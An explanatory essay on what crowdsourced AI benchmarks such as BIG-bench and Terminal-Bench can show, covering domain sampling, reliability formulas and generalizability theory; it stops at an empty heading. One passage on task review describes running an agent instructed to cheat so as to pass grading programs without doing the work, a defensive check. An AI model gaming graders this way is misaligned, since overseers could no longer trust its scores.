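# What Crowdsourced Benchmarks Can and Cannot Reveal About AI Capabilities

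## What a collaborative benchmark is and what is inferred from it

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to different models to compare the results. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defines it as a curated selection of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of performance. The best-known benchmarks today test language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write programs or operate a computer.

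The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, a single question or problem with its scoring rule. One example is "Is the expression *(not True) or False* true or false?" The right answer is "false", which earns one point, and any other reply earns nothing. A task is a group of items with one purpose, usually written by one author or team. Items like this one make up the task Boolean Expressions, which has 250 items in its most widely used version. A model's score on a task is the share of items it answers correctly, and its score on the whole benchmark is usually some average over the tasks. Neither score means much unless it is compared with the score expected from random guessing, which is about 50% on Boolean Expressions because each item has only two possible answers.

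Newer benchmarks often set a job instead of a question. They test agents, which are models with access to tools such as a command line. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides such a task into five parts: a written instruction, an environment with software and files already in place, a working reference solution, a grading program that runs after the agent stops, and limits on processor, memory and time. Each task is in effect one large item, which the agent passes or fails. According to Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, the grading program checks whether the code compiled or the server started, rather than relying on the agent's own account of what it did.

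A collaborative benchmark is one that organizers assemble from tasks or items written by many outside contributors. People who only enter models on its leaderboard don't count as contributors. BIG-bench (2022), with 204 tasks, is the classic example. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 closed-ended academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Its organizers offered prizes and sent human reviewers only the questions that several leading models had failed. *Nature* published the paper in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Terminal-Bench 3.0, a current collection of agent tasks, launched with 74 tasks in seven domains from more than 100 contributors and reviewers.

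### Why organizers ask outsiders

The most obvious reason to crowdsource a benchmark is breadth. A small laboratory team can write a good arithmetic test, but it is unlikely to also write good tests of Persian question-answering, phonetic transcription and tracking chess positions. BIG-bench includes tests of all four.

Crowdsourcing also brings in expertise that no single team holds. In their call for a natural-science edition, the Terminal-Bench organizers ask working scientists for computations from their own research, including simulations, instrument data, and analysis pipelines that they had to build and debug themselves. The organizers argue that existing "AI for science" benchmarks test textbook knowledge or abstract skills such as proposing hypotheses. An outsider to the field could hardly invent the awkward parts of a real workflow, which presumably account for much of the difficulty.

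The third reason is protection against one team's blind spots. Anyone who writes a test makes assumptions about how a solver will approach it. Buchanan and colleagues describe agents that found valid solutions their task's designer had not foreseen, which the grading program then rejected. The same assumption may run through a whole benchmark if one team writes every task, but the assumptions of a hundred contributors should at least partly differ.

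How much protection this gives depends on how much the contributors differ, and even a large group can be very similar. Scale Labs reports that Scale supplied more of the launch tasks for Terminal-Bench 3.0 than any other organization. BIG-bench drew its tasks from the research community. These tasks may not match what people use language models for, as Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) warn in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, and recruiting more researchers would not have fixed any mismatch.

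### From open call to published score

Construction begins with an open call for tasks. The call for Terminal-Bench 3.0, which Terminal-Bench dates to 5 March 2026, required each task to be work that someone would pay a person to do, to have clear instructions and a check that passes correct solutions and fails incorrect ones, and to lie well beyond the reach of current models. Any subject was welcome as long as an agent could do the work from a command line and a program could verify the result. The science edition turned away hypothesis generation and literature review because they did not meet the verification requirement. These collections can therefore be broad only within the work that a machine can grade, which is a narrower range than human work as a whole.

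Contributors then submit tasks. For Terminal-Bench 3.0, they posted an idea and built the task only after a maintainer approved it. BIG-bench accepted tasks as either a data file of questions and answers or a program that runs the test.

Reviewers then look for faults in each task. In the Terminal-Bench 3.0 process, human reviewers, automatic checks and a language model judge all examine a task before it is added. The organizers also run three kinds of agent on it: one using a leading model, to see how hard the task is; one that follows the reference solution, to check that the task can be done; and one instructed to cheat, to see whether an agent can pass the grading program without doing the work.

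Organizers can filter tasks by difficulty at the same time or afterwards. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 call set a target solve rate of at most 30% for the best models at release, and the target for the science edition is 10–20%. The best model at the 3.0 launch, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 34.4%. Because the organizers looked for tasks that AI could not do, this result does not mean that AI can do a third of the computer work people get paid for. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models and tracking changes over time.

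To score models, the organizers must fix the test conditions as well as the correct answers. BIG-bench includes results for prompts with zero, one, two, three or five worked examples, and the same model can do much better with one example than with none. Time limits also affect scores. On Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of 20 percentage points between GPT-5.4's scores with two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), and the gap closed when they gave the agents more time. People usually quote a score as a property of the model alone, although it also depends on these conditions.

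After scoring, the organizers average the results into an overall score and publish it, often with the test items. The benchmark then needs maintenance. Before release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated audits and deliberate attempts to exploit its tasks, but Buchanan and colleagues still found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks. In one, the grading program required the agent to leave a database file exactly unchanged, byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this requirement. Repairs moved some agents by as many as three places in the ranking, although the overall order barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean the same order).

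### BIG-bench and its descendants

BIG-bench, short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, is named after the "imitation game" that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a test of machine intelligence. Kearns says it has 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, including Google and OpenAI. The subjects include linguistics, mathematics, physics, childhood development, software and social bias.

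The benchmark's organizers wanted to measure the models of the day and to extrapolate to the abilities of later ones, so they sought problems that they believed were beyond existing models. They then tested families of models whose sizes, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the contributors, ranged from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They hoped to predict how later models would perform from the curve of score against size. Human experts also worked through the tasks to provide a baseline.

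The collection is uneven. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) notes that some tasks have only the minimum number of examples needed to qualify, and that others lack a proper human baseline. The count also varies, as that paper starts from 212 tasks, not 204. Many tasks are split into subtasks, such as addition with two, three, four or five digits. When Ye and colleagues gathered the published results, they dropped the tasks that exist as programs, the subtasks with fewer than 100 examples and those on which every model scored zero. That left 134 tasks with 313 subtasks. Findings reported for BIG-bench therefore often cover only a filtered, more uniform subset of its tasks.

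Running all of BIG-bench is expensive, so smaller versions appeared. The organizers made BIG-bench Lite as a substitute for the full set. Ye and colleagues counted 42 subtasks in it but could find no account of how the organizers chose them. Without one, it is hard to justify treating a Lite score as an estimate of the full score.

BIG-bench Hard has a clearer origin. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues made it in 2022 to find out whether models do better on difficult tasks when they write out their intermediate steps. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules for leaving a task out:

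- it had more than three subtasks
- it had fewer than 103 examples
- it had no human baseline
- its scoring used something other than multiple choice or an exact match with the right answer
- the best model so far had beaten the average human rater on it

Twenty-three tasks survived. With at most 250 questions sampled from each subtask, they came to 6,511 questions.

Only the last of these rules concerns difficulty. The others are for convenience, and they account for most of the excluded tasks. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* reports that a similar selection, with somewhat stricter limits and no test of difficulty, kept 57 of 212 tasks. "Hard" therefore describes tasks that were hard for the models of 2022 and were also simple in format, large enough and easy to grade.

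BIG-bench Hard still became the "de facto standard" for evaluating general reasoning, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025). The OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, used it as one of six tests and had scored more than 4,500 models by the time it closed in March 2025. By then the leading models scored above 90% on BIG-bench Hard, and developers had begun to leave it out of their reports. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* also lists weaknesses that had been there from the start. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers. Some tasks can be solved with shortcuts. For example, in a task about recognizing shapes from drawing commands, three "line" commands always meant a triangle.

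BIG-bench Extra Hard replaces each of the 23 tasks with a new, harder one that tests similar skills. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote some of the new tasks and adapted others from existing research datasets. They revised each task until two reference models both scored below 70%, and the finished benchmark has 4,520 questions. Although it descends from a collaborative benchmark, it is not quite one itself because a single team decided what went in. It therefore may not have whatever protection against blind spots the original gained from its 450 authors.

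### Three inferences from the scores

Scores on a collection of this size are meant to support conclusions that go beyond how models do on its particular questions. Three kinds of conclusion are common.

The most common inference is from a score to a general ability: for example, that a model is good at reasoning because it gets 90% on BIG-bench Hard. Kearns observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Kazemi and colleagues do argue for this inference, on the grounds that BIG-bench Hard covers so many reasoning skills that it is a good proxy for reasoning in general. The inference has two steps, and either can fail. The first is from the tasks in the collection to the domain, the whole set of tasks about which the score is meant to be informative. Contributors wrote very few of the tasks in that domain. The second is from success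 across the domain to the ability in the label, and it depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Phan and colleagues are careful about this second step for Humanity's Last Exam. They write that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

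Researchers also draw inferences from how scores change as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In their first example, taken from BIG-bench, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. Researchers still dispute how much of such a jump comes from a change in the model and how much from the scoring rule. If the jumps are real, they make it harder to predict what future models can do from the trend in scores, as BIG-bench originally planned.

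Finally, people use collaborative benchmarks to infer whether a model has dangerous abilities. They may conclude that a model can hack because it broke into a simulated network, or that it can't because it failed every hacking task in a collection. The second conclusion demands far more of the collection. One success is enough to show that an ability exists, but failures are evidence of its absence only if the tasks were good enough and testers tried hard enough to elicit the ability. Sometimes the relevant tasks are missing altogether. Phan and colleagues offer Humanity's Last Exam as a common reference point for policymakers weighing AI's potential risks, yet its submission rules prohibited any content related to weapons of mass destruction. A score on the exam is therefore only indirect evidence about that danger, based on what it shows about a model's general scientific knowledge.

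## Whether contributed tasks are a sample of anything

A psychologist can't ask a child about every word in English, so she asks about fifty and estimates the child's vocabulary from the answers. If she picked the words at random from a dictionary and the child knew thirty of them, the child probably knows about 60% of that dictionary, give or take 14 percentage points. Psychologists call this reasoning domain sampling. People reason the same way, usually without saying so, when they take a BIG-bench average as an estimate of how well a model handles language tasks in general.

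### The domain-sampling argument

The argument's premises are that the domain is a definite set of tasks and that the tester drew the test's tasks from it at random. If both are true, a model's average on the test is an unbiased estimate of its average over the domain, and the tester can calculate the standard error. Suppose a model averages 60% over 204 tasks, and its task scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error is 30/√204, or about 2 points, so the domain average very probably lies between 56% and 64%.

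The psychologist Robert Tryon set out this view of testing in 1957, and Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory* made it standard teaching. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) then reinterpreted reliability as how well one can generalize from an observation to a "universe" of observations, their word for the domain. They argued that the observations need not be equivalent, as long as the tester samples them at random. This matters for a collection like BIG-bench, whose tasks, such as chess and Persian reading, are not equivalent.

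Researchers mostly want to compare models, so they also need to know whether the differences between models would hold up on another set of tasks. That is the test's reliability. If there are k tasks, and scores on any two of them correlate across models at r on average, then

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. If each task's scores are scaled to have a variance of 1 across models, the total of a model's k scores has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, which is 1 for each task plus r for each ordered pair of different tasks. If a second set of k tasks comes from the same domain, each task in one set correlates at r with each task in the other, so the two totals have a covariance of k²r. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the formula, which is therefore the expected correlation between the two sets. Cronbach interpreted alpha, the most widely used estimate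 of reliability, the same way in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests* (1951).

With 204 tasks and an average correlation of 0.1, the formula gives a reliability of 20.4/21.3, or about 0.96. A correlation of 0.1 is very weak, since a model's score on one task accounts for only 1% of the variation in scores on another. Yet two separate sets of 204 such tasks would put the models in nearly the same order, because the variance in total scores that comes from what the tasks share grows with the square of the number of tasks, while the variance specific to individual tasks grows only in proportion to that number. With 23 tasks, the number in BIG-bench Hard, the same correlation gives a reliability of 0.72.

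The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the real correlation depends on which models are compared. Correlations tend to be high when the models range from tiny to enormous, because the large ones do better at nearly everything. They shrink when all the models are about equally good. At an average correlation of 0.02, 204 tasks have a reliability of only 0.81. A benchmark that reliably separates weak models from strong ones may therefore do much worse at separating the best three or four.

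### Why a reliable average need not measure one ability

A reliability of 0.96 is weak evidence that the tasks all measure the same thing, because the formula uses only the average correlation between tasks and ignores the pattern of correlations.

Suppose that 102 of the tasks test arithmetic and the other 102 test knowledge of idioms. Any two tasks in the same half correlate at 0.2, and tasks in different halves have zero correlation, so a model's skill at arithmetic doesn't predict its knowledge of idioms. About half of all pairs of tasks come from the same half, which makes the average correlation just under 0.1, and the reliability is again 0.96. The average score would be highly repeatable, but it would combine two unrelated abilities, and two models with opposite strengths could get the same average. Similarly, a decathlon total can be a good way to choose a winner, but it doesn't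 measure any single athletic ability.

Cronbach advised testers to divide a test into its distinct subtests before applying the formula. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, prefers another coefficient, omega, partly because calculating it involves checking whether a single common factor fits the items. Both precautions require task-by-task results for a good number of models, not just overall scores.

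### Whether anyone drew a sample

So far the random draw has been an assumption, one that the psychologist Jane Loevinger attacked in 1965. Loevinger argued that a population must have members one could in principle list, even if the list never ended. Nobody can list all possible tests or give a rule that would generate them, so it makes no sense to call an actual test a random sample of them. Test writers make up their items rather than drawing them from an existing set.

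McDonald defends item domains but still grants much of this. McDonald argues that without a domain, we would have to say that adding or removing a single item changes what a test measures, which would make most of test theory pointless. But test writers may have no rule for deciding what belongs to the domain. They may also run out of items, as with a test on the keys of Beethoven's nine symphonies. Even when the rule is clear, McDonald doesn't think writing items resembles randomly sampling people from a population. Writers probably produce their best items first, and the later ones fit the domain less clearly and start to fall into clusters.

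An open call is even further from a random draw. Contributors decide whether to take part and which subjects to cover, and organizers reject some of what they submit. Rewards and difficulty filters, discussed in a later section, also affect which tasks are included. As a result, no task in the domain has a known chance of entering the collection.

The lack of known chances is a more serious problem than the lack of equal ones. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes a system's average performance as

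Φ = Σ p(μ) · E[R(μ)]

where μ stands for a problem, E[R(μ)] is the system's expected result on it, and p(μ) is the weight of that problem in the domain. Testers who know the weights need not sample in proportion to them. They can deliberately take extra problems from a rare category and scale the results back afterwards, as pollsters do with small groups of voters, and Hernández-Orallo recommends methods of this kind because they reduce error. With an open call there is nothing to scale back to. If twelve teams submit logic puzzles and one submits a task on reading contracts, logic puzzles get twelve times the weight in a simple average of tasks, and nobody ever decided that they should. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe benchmark questions in general as draws from an implicitly defined distribution. They argue that evaluators should begin with an explicit theory of what it means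 to be capable.

Adding contributors does not correct this. If a program can grade half the tasks in a domain of computer work, and a model scores 60% on that half and 40% on the rest, the model's average for the domain is 50%. A call for tasks that accepts only machine-gradable ones, as the Terminal-Bench calls do, would produce a score near 60% however many tasks came in. With 204 tasks and the standard deviation used earlier, the margin of error would run from 56% to 64%, which excludes the true average. With 2,000 tasks the margin would be narrower but still centered near 60%.

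Contributors may also resemble one another, which would make the margin of error too small. If the 204 tasks came in groups of four, each written by one team with one way of thinking, and a model's scores within a group correlated at 0.5 after adjusting for its overall average, the collection would have the precision of about 82 independent tasks (204 divided by 1 + 3 × 0.5). The number of tasks or authors is therefore an upper limit on the amount of independent evidence in a collection, unless scores on its tasks are negatively correlated.

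### The island in the river

The statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey suggested a way to live with this problem in 1956. The blog post *Two spans of the bridge of inference* (2024) quotes the passage. In their example, a geneticist experiments on fruit flies of one race of one species. Statistics can support conclusions only about that race, but the geneticist will usually extend them to the species, to all fruit flies or to a larger group of insects, and will often be right to. Cornfield and Tukey compare this to a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island. Statistics supports the span to the island, and knowledge of the subject has to support the rest of the bridge.

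One could treat the 204 BIG-bench tasks as a random draw from all the tasks that AI researchers could have submitted to the same call and that the same reviewers would have accepted. This is an assumption, but a fairly mild one if the tasks are reasonably independent of each other. A reliability of 0.96 applies only to generalizing from the 204 tasks to that imaginary set. Generalizing further, to language tasks in general or to the tasks people bring to a chatbot, requires other evidence, such as a record of benchmark scores predicting how models do in actual use.

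This answers Loevinger only by narrowing the statistical claim. It still seems the right answer, because it lets people use the error formulas without pretending that they justify the whole inference. It also makes someone responsible for saying which tasks the formulas do cover. Generalizability theory, the subject of the next section, gives that job to the investigator. In an example from Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2025), an investigator named Smith, who studies writing tests, decides which essay prompts and raters count as acceptable. Another investigator could decide differently and would then be using the same scores to answer a different question. BIG-bench's users are in Smith's position, but few have said which tasks they would accept.

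### Fixed tasks and random tasks

How far a conclusion generalizes also depends on whether the analyst treats the tasks as fixed, meaning they are the only tasks of interest, or as random, meaning they stand in for others that could have been used instead.

The psycholinguist Herbert Clark made this distinction famous in 1973 when he attacked a habit in language research. Experimenters would show people a set of words, find that they responded faster to one kind than to another, and announce a result about language. The statistics accounted for the possibility that other people would respond differently, but not that other words would give a different result. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Chang and Lane, in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, restate the rule that an analysis that treats the stimuli as fixed cannot be generalized to the population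 of stimuli. They add that researchers outside psycholinguistics have paid surprisingly little attention to the issue.

The choice can change the error by a factor of ten. Suppose a model scores 80% on BIG-bench Hard, which has 23 tasks and 6,511 questions, and its task scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| What the analyst treats as random | What the 80% estimates | Standard error from sampling |
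|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The score on these 6,511 questions | None |
| Questions, with the tasks fixed | The average on these 23 kinds of task | About 0.4 points |
| Tasks | The average over the domain behind the 23 tasks | About 4 points |

All three analyses are legitimate. A developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model is worse at these particular tasks should treat the tasks as fixed, which makes it possible to detect quite small changes. Someone who says the model is good at reasoning is also making a claim about other tasks, so they need to use the larger error. Clark described the mistake of using the smaller error to support this broader claim.

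Labelling the tasks as random in software does not make them a random sample. The 4-point error is correct for tasks that would have passed the same rules about format, size and difficulty, but it does not account for the difference between those tasks and reasoning in general.

### How benchmark builders choose their items

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on current practice. For the study, 29 expert reviewers coded 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, taken from the proceedings of six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. The sample covers all kinds of benchmarks, not only collaborative ones, and excludes those that companies released without peer review.

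Random sampling from a defined set was uncommon. It supplied at least some of the items in 17.1% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 7.0%. Convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is easy to get, was the only method in 12.3%. Bean and colleagues also report a figure of 27.0%, but describe it in one place as a further group that used convenience sampling in part and in another as everyone who used it, so the total is either about 39% or 27%. The most common approach, used in 55.2% of the benchmarks, was to define a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it. This can give good coverage, but it doesn't by itself justify the error formulas.

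Using questions because they are convenient has consequences that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Students take it without calculators, so the organizers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's results on AIME questions would therefore not predict how it does on the same kinds of problem with large, awkward numbers.

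The papers did somewhat better on construct validity. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to, though this could be as modest as pointing out that the tasks came from real coding work. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, which leaves the boundaries of the domain unclear. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

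### Uneven coverage under a single label

Even a benchmark with a clear label can cover some parts of a skill far better than others. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search tool for checking this coverage. A user describes a skill in ordinary words, and a language model turns the description into sample questions. The tool then finds the closest matches among about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites, and another language model judges whether each match is relevant. The team wrote six variants of each of 20 broad skills, which differed in only one respect.

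For the skill of writing a function, the variants were programming languages. The judge rated 87% of the retrieved items as relevant for Python, 74% for C++, 48% for Rust, 35% for JavaScript, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. Creative writing was less lopsided, with 76% for fantasy stories and 52% for historical fiction. These are shares of what the search returned, not of any benchmark, so they do not mean that Python has nine times as many items as Go. They do suggest that a high score for "coding" may be mostly a score for Python and C++. Java's place below Rust is also unlikely to reflect how much programmers use the two languages.

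A weak point of the method is its judge, a language model. On broad skills, it rated items as more relevant than human annotators did (0.91 against 0.80 on average), and its ratings agreed only weakly with theirs about which searches had gone best. But leniency alone would probably not create a gap as wide as the one between Python and Go, and a plain keyword search produced the same trends.

Diddee and colleagues also examined BIG-bench's Hindu Knowledge task, which covers the hierarchy of deities but not, for example, the origins of spiritual texts. They ranked eight models on that task and again on items about Hinduism that their tool had found elsewhere. Some of the best models on the BIG-bench task ranked near the bottom on the new items. Many of the new items asked the model to complete a passage from a how-to article, so the two sets had little in common besides their topic. A simpler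 reading than the failure of one test is that "knowledge of Hinduism" is not yet a domain, because it doesn't specify what a model must do with the knowledge.

### Defining the domain first

The alternative to an open call is to define the domain before anyone writes an item. This is easy for some tasks. A rule might specify every expression that combines "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not", up to a certain length. A computer can then generate expressions at random. The rule is the generating principle that Loevinger found missing, so the objection no longer applies. Hernández-Orallo favours such generators partly because they fix the set of problems and the weight of each one. A large supply of fresh problems also makes it harder for developers to tailor a system to the test. But generators have trouble with realistic material and can produce problems that nobody would ever face.

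A collaborative benchmark can contain many tasks that each sample a well-defined set of questions, without the tasks themselves being a sample of any well-defined set. For example, a few hundred two-digit addition problems are a fair sample of all such problems. But no rule requires the benchmark to include addition alongside chess and phonetics, or to give it the same weight.

For broader abilities, the domain has to come from some kind of catalogue. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that medicine already has detailed catalogues of diseases, symptoms, procedures and drugs. Hospital records show how often each entry appears among a given group of patients, and these frequencies could be used as weights. A benchmark builder could then sample from the catalogue, or measure how much of it an existing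 benchmark covers. The paper's example of such a check is the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire that an earlier researcher compared with the official diagnostic criteria for depression. It fully covered six of the nine criteria, partly covered two, and left out agitation. Nobody can check BIG-bench this way, because there is no list of criteria to compare it with.

A job taxonomy could do the same for work in general. O*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor, lists typical tasks for hundreds of occupations. A benchmark builder could weight the occupations by hours worked, draw tasks at random and pay people in those jobs to write the items. The score would then estimate the share of listed work that a model can do under test conditions. But the people who compile O*NET also overlook some kinds of work, and working scientists who answer an open call may submit problems that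 no taxonomy has a heading for.

The two methods can be combined. Organizers could publish a taxonomy with their call, ask contributors to say where each task belongs, and commission tasks for the categories that receive none. The contributors would still not be a random sample of any population, and tasks in the same category might still be too similar. But the organizers could choose and publish the weight of each category instead of letting the mix of submissions determine it, and readers who preferred other weights could recalculate the average.

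## Separating the sources of a score: generalizability theory

The Spearman–Brown formula combines everything that makes a score unrepeatable into a single error term, but benchmark organizers need to tell the kinds of error apart because each needs a different remedy. They need more tasks if scores shift because some tasks happen to suit some models, and more graders or a clearer scoring guide if scores shift because graders disagree. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the error into parts and estimates the size of each. Educational researchers developed it for people taking tests, but Brennan notes that the objects of measurement can be something else, such as whole school classes. In AI benchmarks, the objects of measurement are models.

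### The parts of a score

Suppose three models attempt three tasks and get these invented scores, in percent:

| | Arithmetic | Chess | Persian reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Model C | 50 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Average | 70 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Each score is a sum of five parts:

X = μ + ν(m) + ν(t) + ν(mt) + e

The grand mean, μ, is 50. The model effect, ν(m), is a model's average minus the grand mean, so it is +20 for Model A, 0 for B and −20 for C. The task effect, ν(t), is +20 for arithmetic and −10 for both chess and Persian. Adding these three parts gives Model A an expected score of 50 + 20 − 10 = 60 on both chess and Persian. It scored 50 on chess and 70 on Persian, which leaves differences of −10 and +10 to explain.

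The last two parts of the sum are the model-by-task effect, ν(mt), and the residual, e. The model-by-task effect is a model's lasting tendency to do better or worse on a particular task than the averages suggest. The residual is luck, which would vary between attempts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, explains that analysts can separate the two only if models attempt each task more than once. With one attempt per task, analysts have to treat them as a single quantity.

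Strictly speaking, the averages that define these effects are taken over every task in the domain and every model in some larger population. A model's universe score is its average over the whole domain, μ + ν(m), and the 70% in the table is an estimate of it.

### Estimating the components: the G study

A variance component is the variance of one kind of effect. Because the effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of single scores:

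σ²(X) = σ²(m) + σ²(t) + σ²(mt,e)

The last term combines the model-by-task effect with the residual. Researchers estimate these components by running a round of testing called a generalizability study, or G study.

In the invented table, four of the nine scores differ from their expected values by 10 points and the other five match exactly, so the squared differences add up to 400. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, the number of differences free to vary, gives 100 for σ²(mt,e).

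The three model averages, 70, 50 and 30, have a variance of 400. This overestimates σ²(m), because each average rests on only three tasks, so the 400 includes a third of the model-by-task and residual variance. Subtracting that third, 100/3, leaves about 367. The same steps for the task averages give 300 − 100/3, or about 267. The standard deviations are about 19 points for models, about 16 for tasks, and 10 for the remainder.

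With few models or tasks, the subtraction can produce a negative estimate, even though a true variance cannot be negative. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* attributes this to sampling error and notes that analysts often set such estimates to zero. It recommends large samples and, where possible, a crossed design, in which every model attempts every task.

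### Planning a test: the D study

A D study, or decision study, uses the components to predict how precise a planned test would be, even if that test differs in size from the G study. Averaging over k tasks divides the task component and the remainder by k but leaves the model component unchanged. Which of these terms count as error depends on what someone wants to claim.

If the claim is about ranking, an unusually hard set of tasks does no harm, because every model faces the same set and they all lose the same number of points. Only the remainder can change their order. The generalizability coefficient is therefore

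Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mt,e)/k]

For the three tasks above, this is 367/(367 + 33), or about 0.92. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) shows that with only one facet, this ratio is the Spearman–Brown formula in another form, and its usual estimate equals Cronbach's alpha.

Other claims are absolute, such as "this model would score above 80% across the domain". For these, the difficulty of the tasks matters. The tester may have drawn an easy set, in which case every model looks better than it is. The dependability coefficient therefore counts the task component as error too:

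Φ = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(t)/k + σ²(mt,e)/k]

In the example, Φ is 367/(367 + 89 + 33), or 0.75. The nine scores are better evidence for the order of the models than for the level of any one model.

The standard error of a model's level is √(89 + 33), or about 11 points, so Model A's 70% is compatible with a domain average anywhere from 48% to 92%. With 30 tasks of the same kind, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and it would be fairly safe to claim that Model A's domain average is above 60%.

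Brennan also gives a version of Φ for sorting test-takers into those above and below a cut score. It adds the squared distance between the grand mean and the cut score to both the numerator and the denominator. With a grand mean of 50% and a cut score of 80%, the coefficient rises from 0.75 to 0.91. Most models in such a population score so far below 80% that even a rough test classifies them correctly, but the higher coefficient doesn't mean the test can reliably classify a model that scores 79%.

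The 0-to-1 scale can also mislead people about how much effort an improvement takes. Brennan calculates that raising a generalizability coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

Evaluations of language models allow unusual freedom to trade one facet against another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that items, prompt wordings and repeated attempts all draw on the same computing budget, and recommends a small pilot study to find where the variance lies. New tasks from new contributors are harder to trade in this way because they take people's time.

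### What a school science test showed

The best-known lesson of the theory comes from schools. In 1989–90, California ran a voluntary statewide science assessment in which students moved through five stations, spending about 15 minutes at each. They worked out which materials conduct electricity, classified leaves, identified a rock, measured properties of water and investigated why fish were dying in a lake. Three graders scored every student's work at every station from 0 to 4. Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, reports the variance components:

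| Source | Component | What a large value would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.298 | Some students do better across all tasks |
| Task | 0.092 | Some tasks are harder than others |
| Grader | 0.003 | Some graders are stricter than others |
| Student by task | 0.493 | The ranking of students changes from task to task |
| Student by grader | 0.000 | The ranking of students changes from grader to grader |
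| Task by grader | 0.002 | Graders differ over which tasks are hardest |
| Residual | 0.148 | Everything else |

The student-by-task component was much larger than the student component. A student who did well with the rock might do badly with the fish, so five tasks gave only weak evidence of anyone's ability in science. The choice of grader made little difference to the scores.

With five tasks and three graders, the error variance for ranking is 0.493/5 + 0.148/15, or about 0.11, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.73. With ten tasks and one grader, the error variance is 0.493/10 + 0.148/10, or about 0.06, and the coefficient is 0.82. The second plan is more reliable even though it yields 10 scores per student instead of 15, because adding tasks averages out a student's luck with the subjects, while adding graders only means that more people read the same work.

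The Spearman–Brown formula overestimates the benefit of a second grader here. With five tasks and one grader, the coefficient is 0.70. Adding a second grader doubles the number of scores, so the formula predicts 0.82. The actual coefficient is 0.72, because the second grader does not reduce the student-by-task variance.

Agreement between graders can mislead in the same way. Brennan's components imply that two graders who score the same task would correlate at about 0.84, but a score from a single task and a single grader has a generalizability coefficient of only 0.32. The graders agree partly because both see the same lucky or unlucky match between student and task, which isn't a sign of general ability. The automatic grading programs used in many AI benchmarks may be perfectly consistent, but that would be equally weak evidence that a score generalizes to other tasks.

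The students attempted each task only once, so the component of 0.493 also includes any variation from one day to the next. Brennan reports that when other researchers had students repeat science tasks on a second occasion, the variation specific to a combination of student, task and occasion was usually much larger than the stable student-by-task variation. Some of the apparent mismatch between students and tasks may therefore reflect how students happened to perform that day. Adding tasks still helps, since it averages out both kinds of variation, but the figure doesn't justify saying that a particular student is weak at rocks.

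Brennan found large student-by-task components in almost all the performance assessments in the literature. The next section examines whether language models show the same pattern. If they do, organizers will be tempted to reduce the component by making the tasks more alike. A collection of 200 slight variations on one arithmetic problem would have an excellent coefficient, but it would measure something few people want to know. Brennan warns that narrowing the domain in this way makes a test more reliable but less valid.

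### When tasks come in batches

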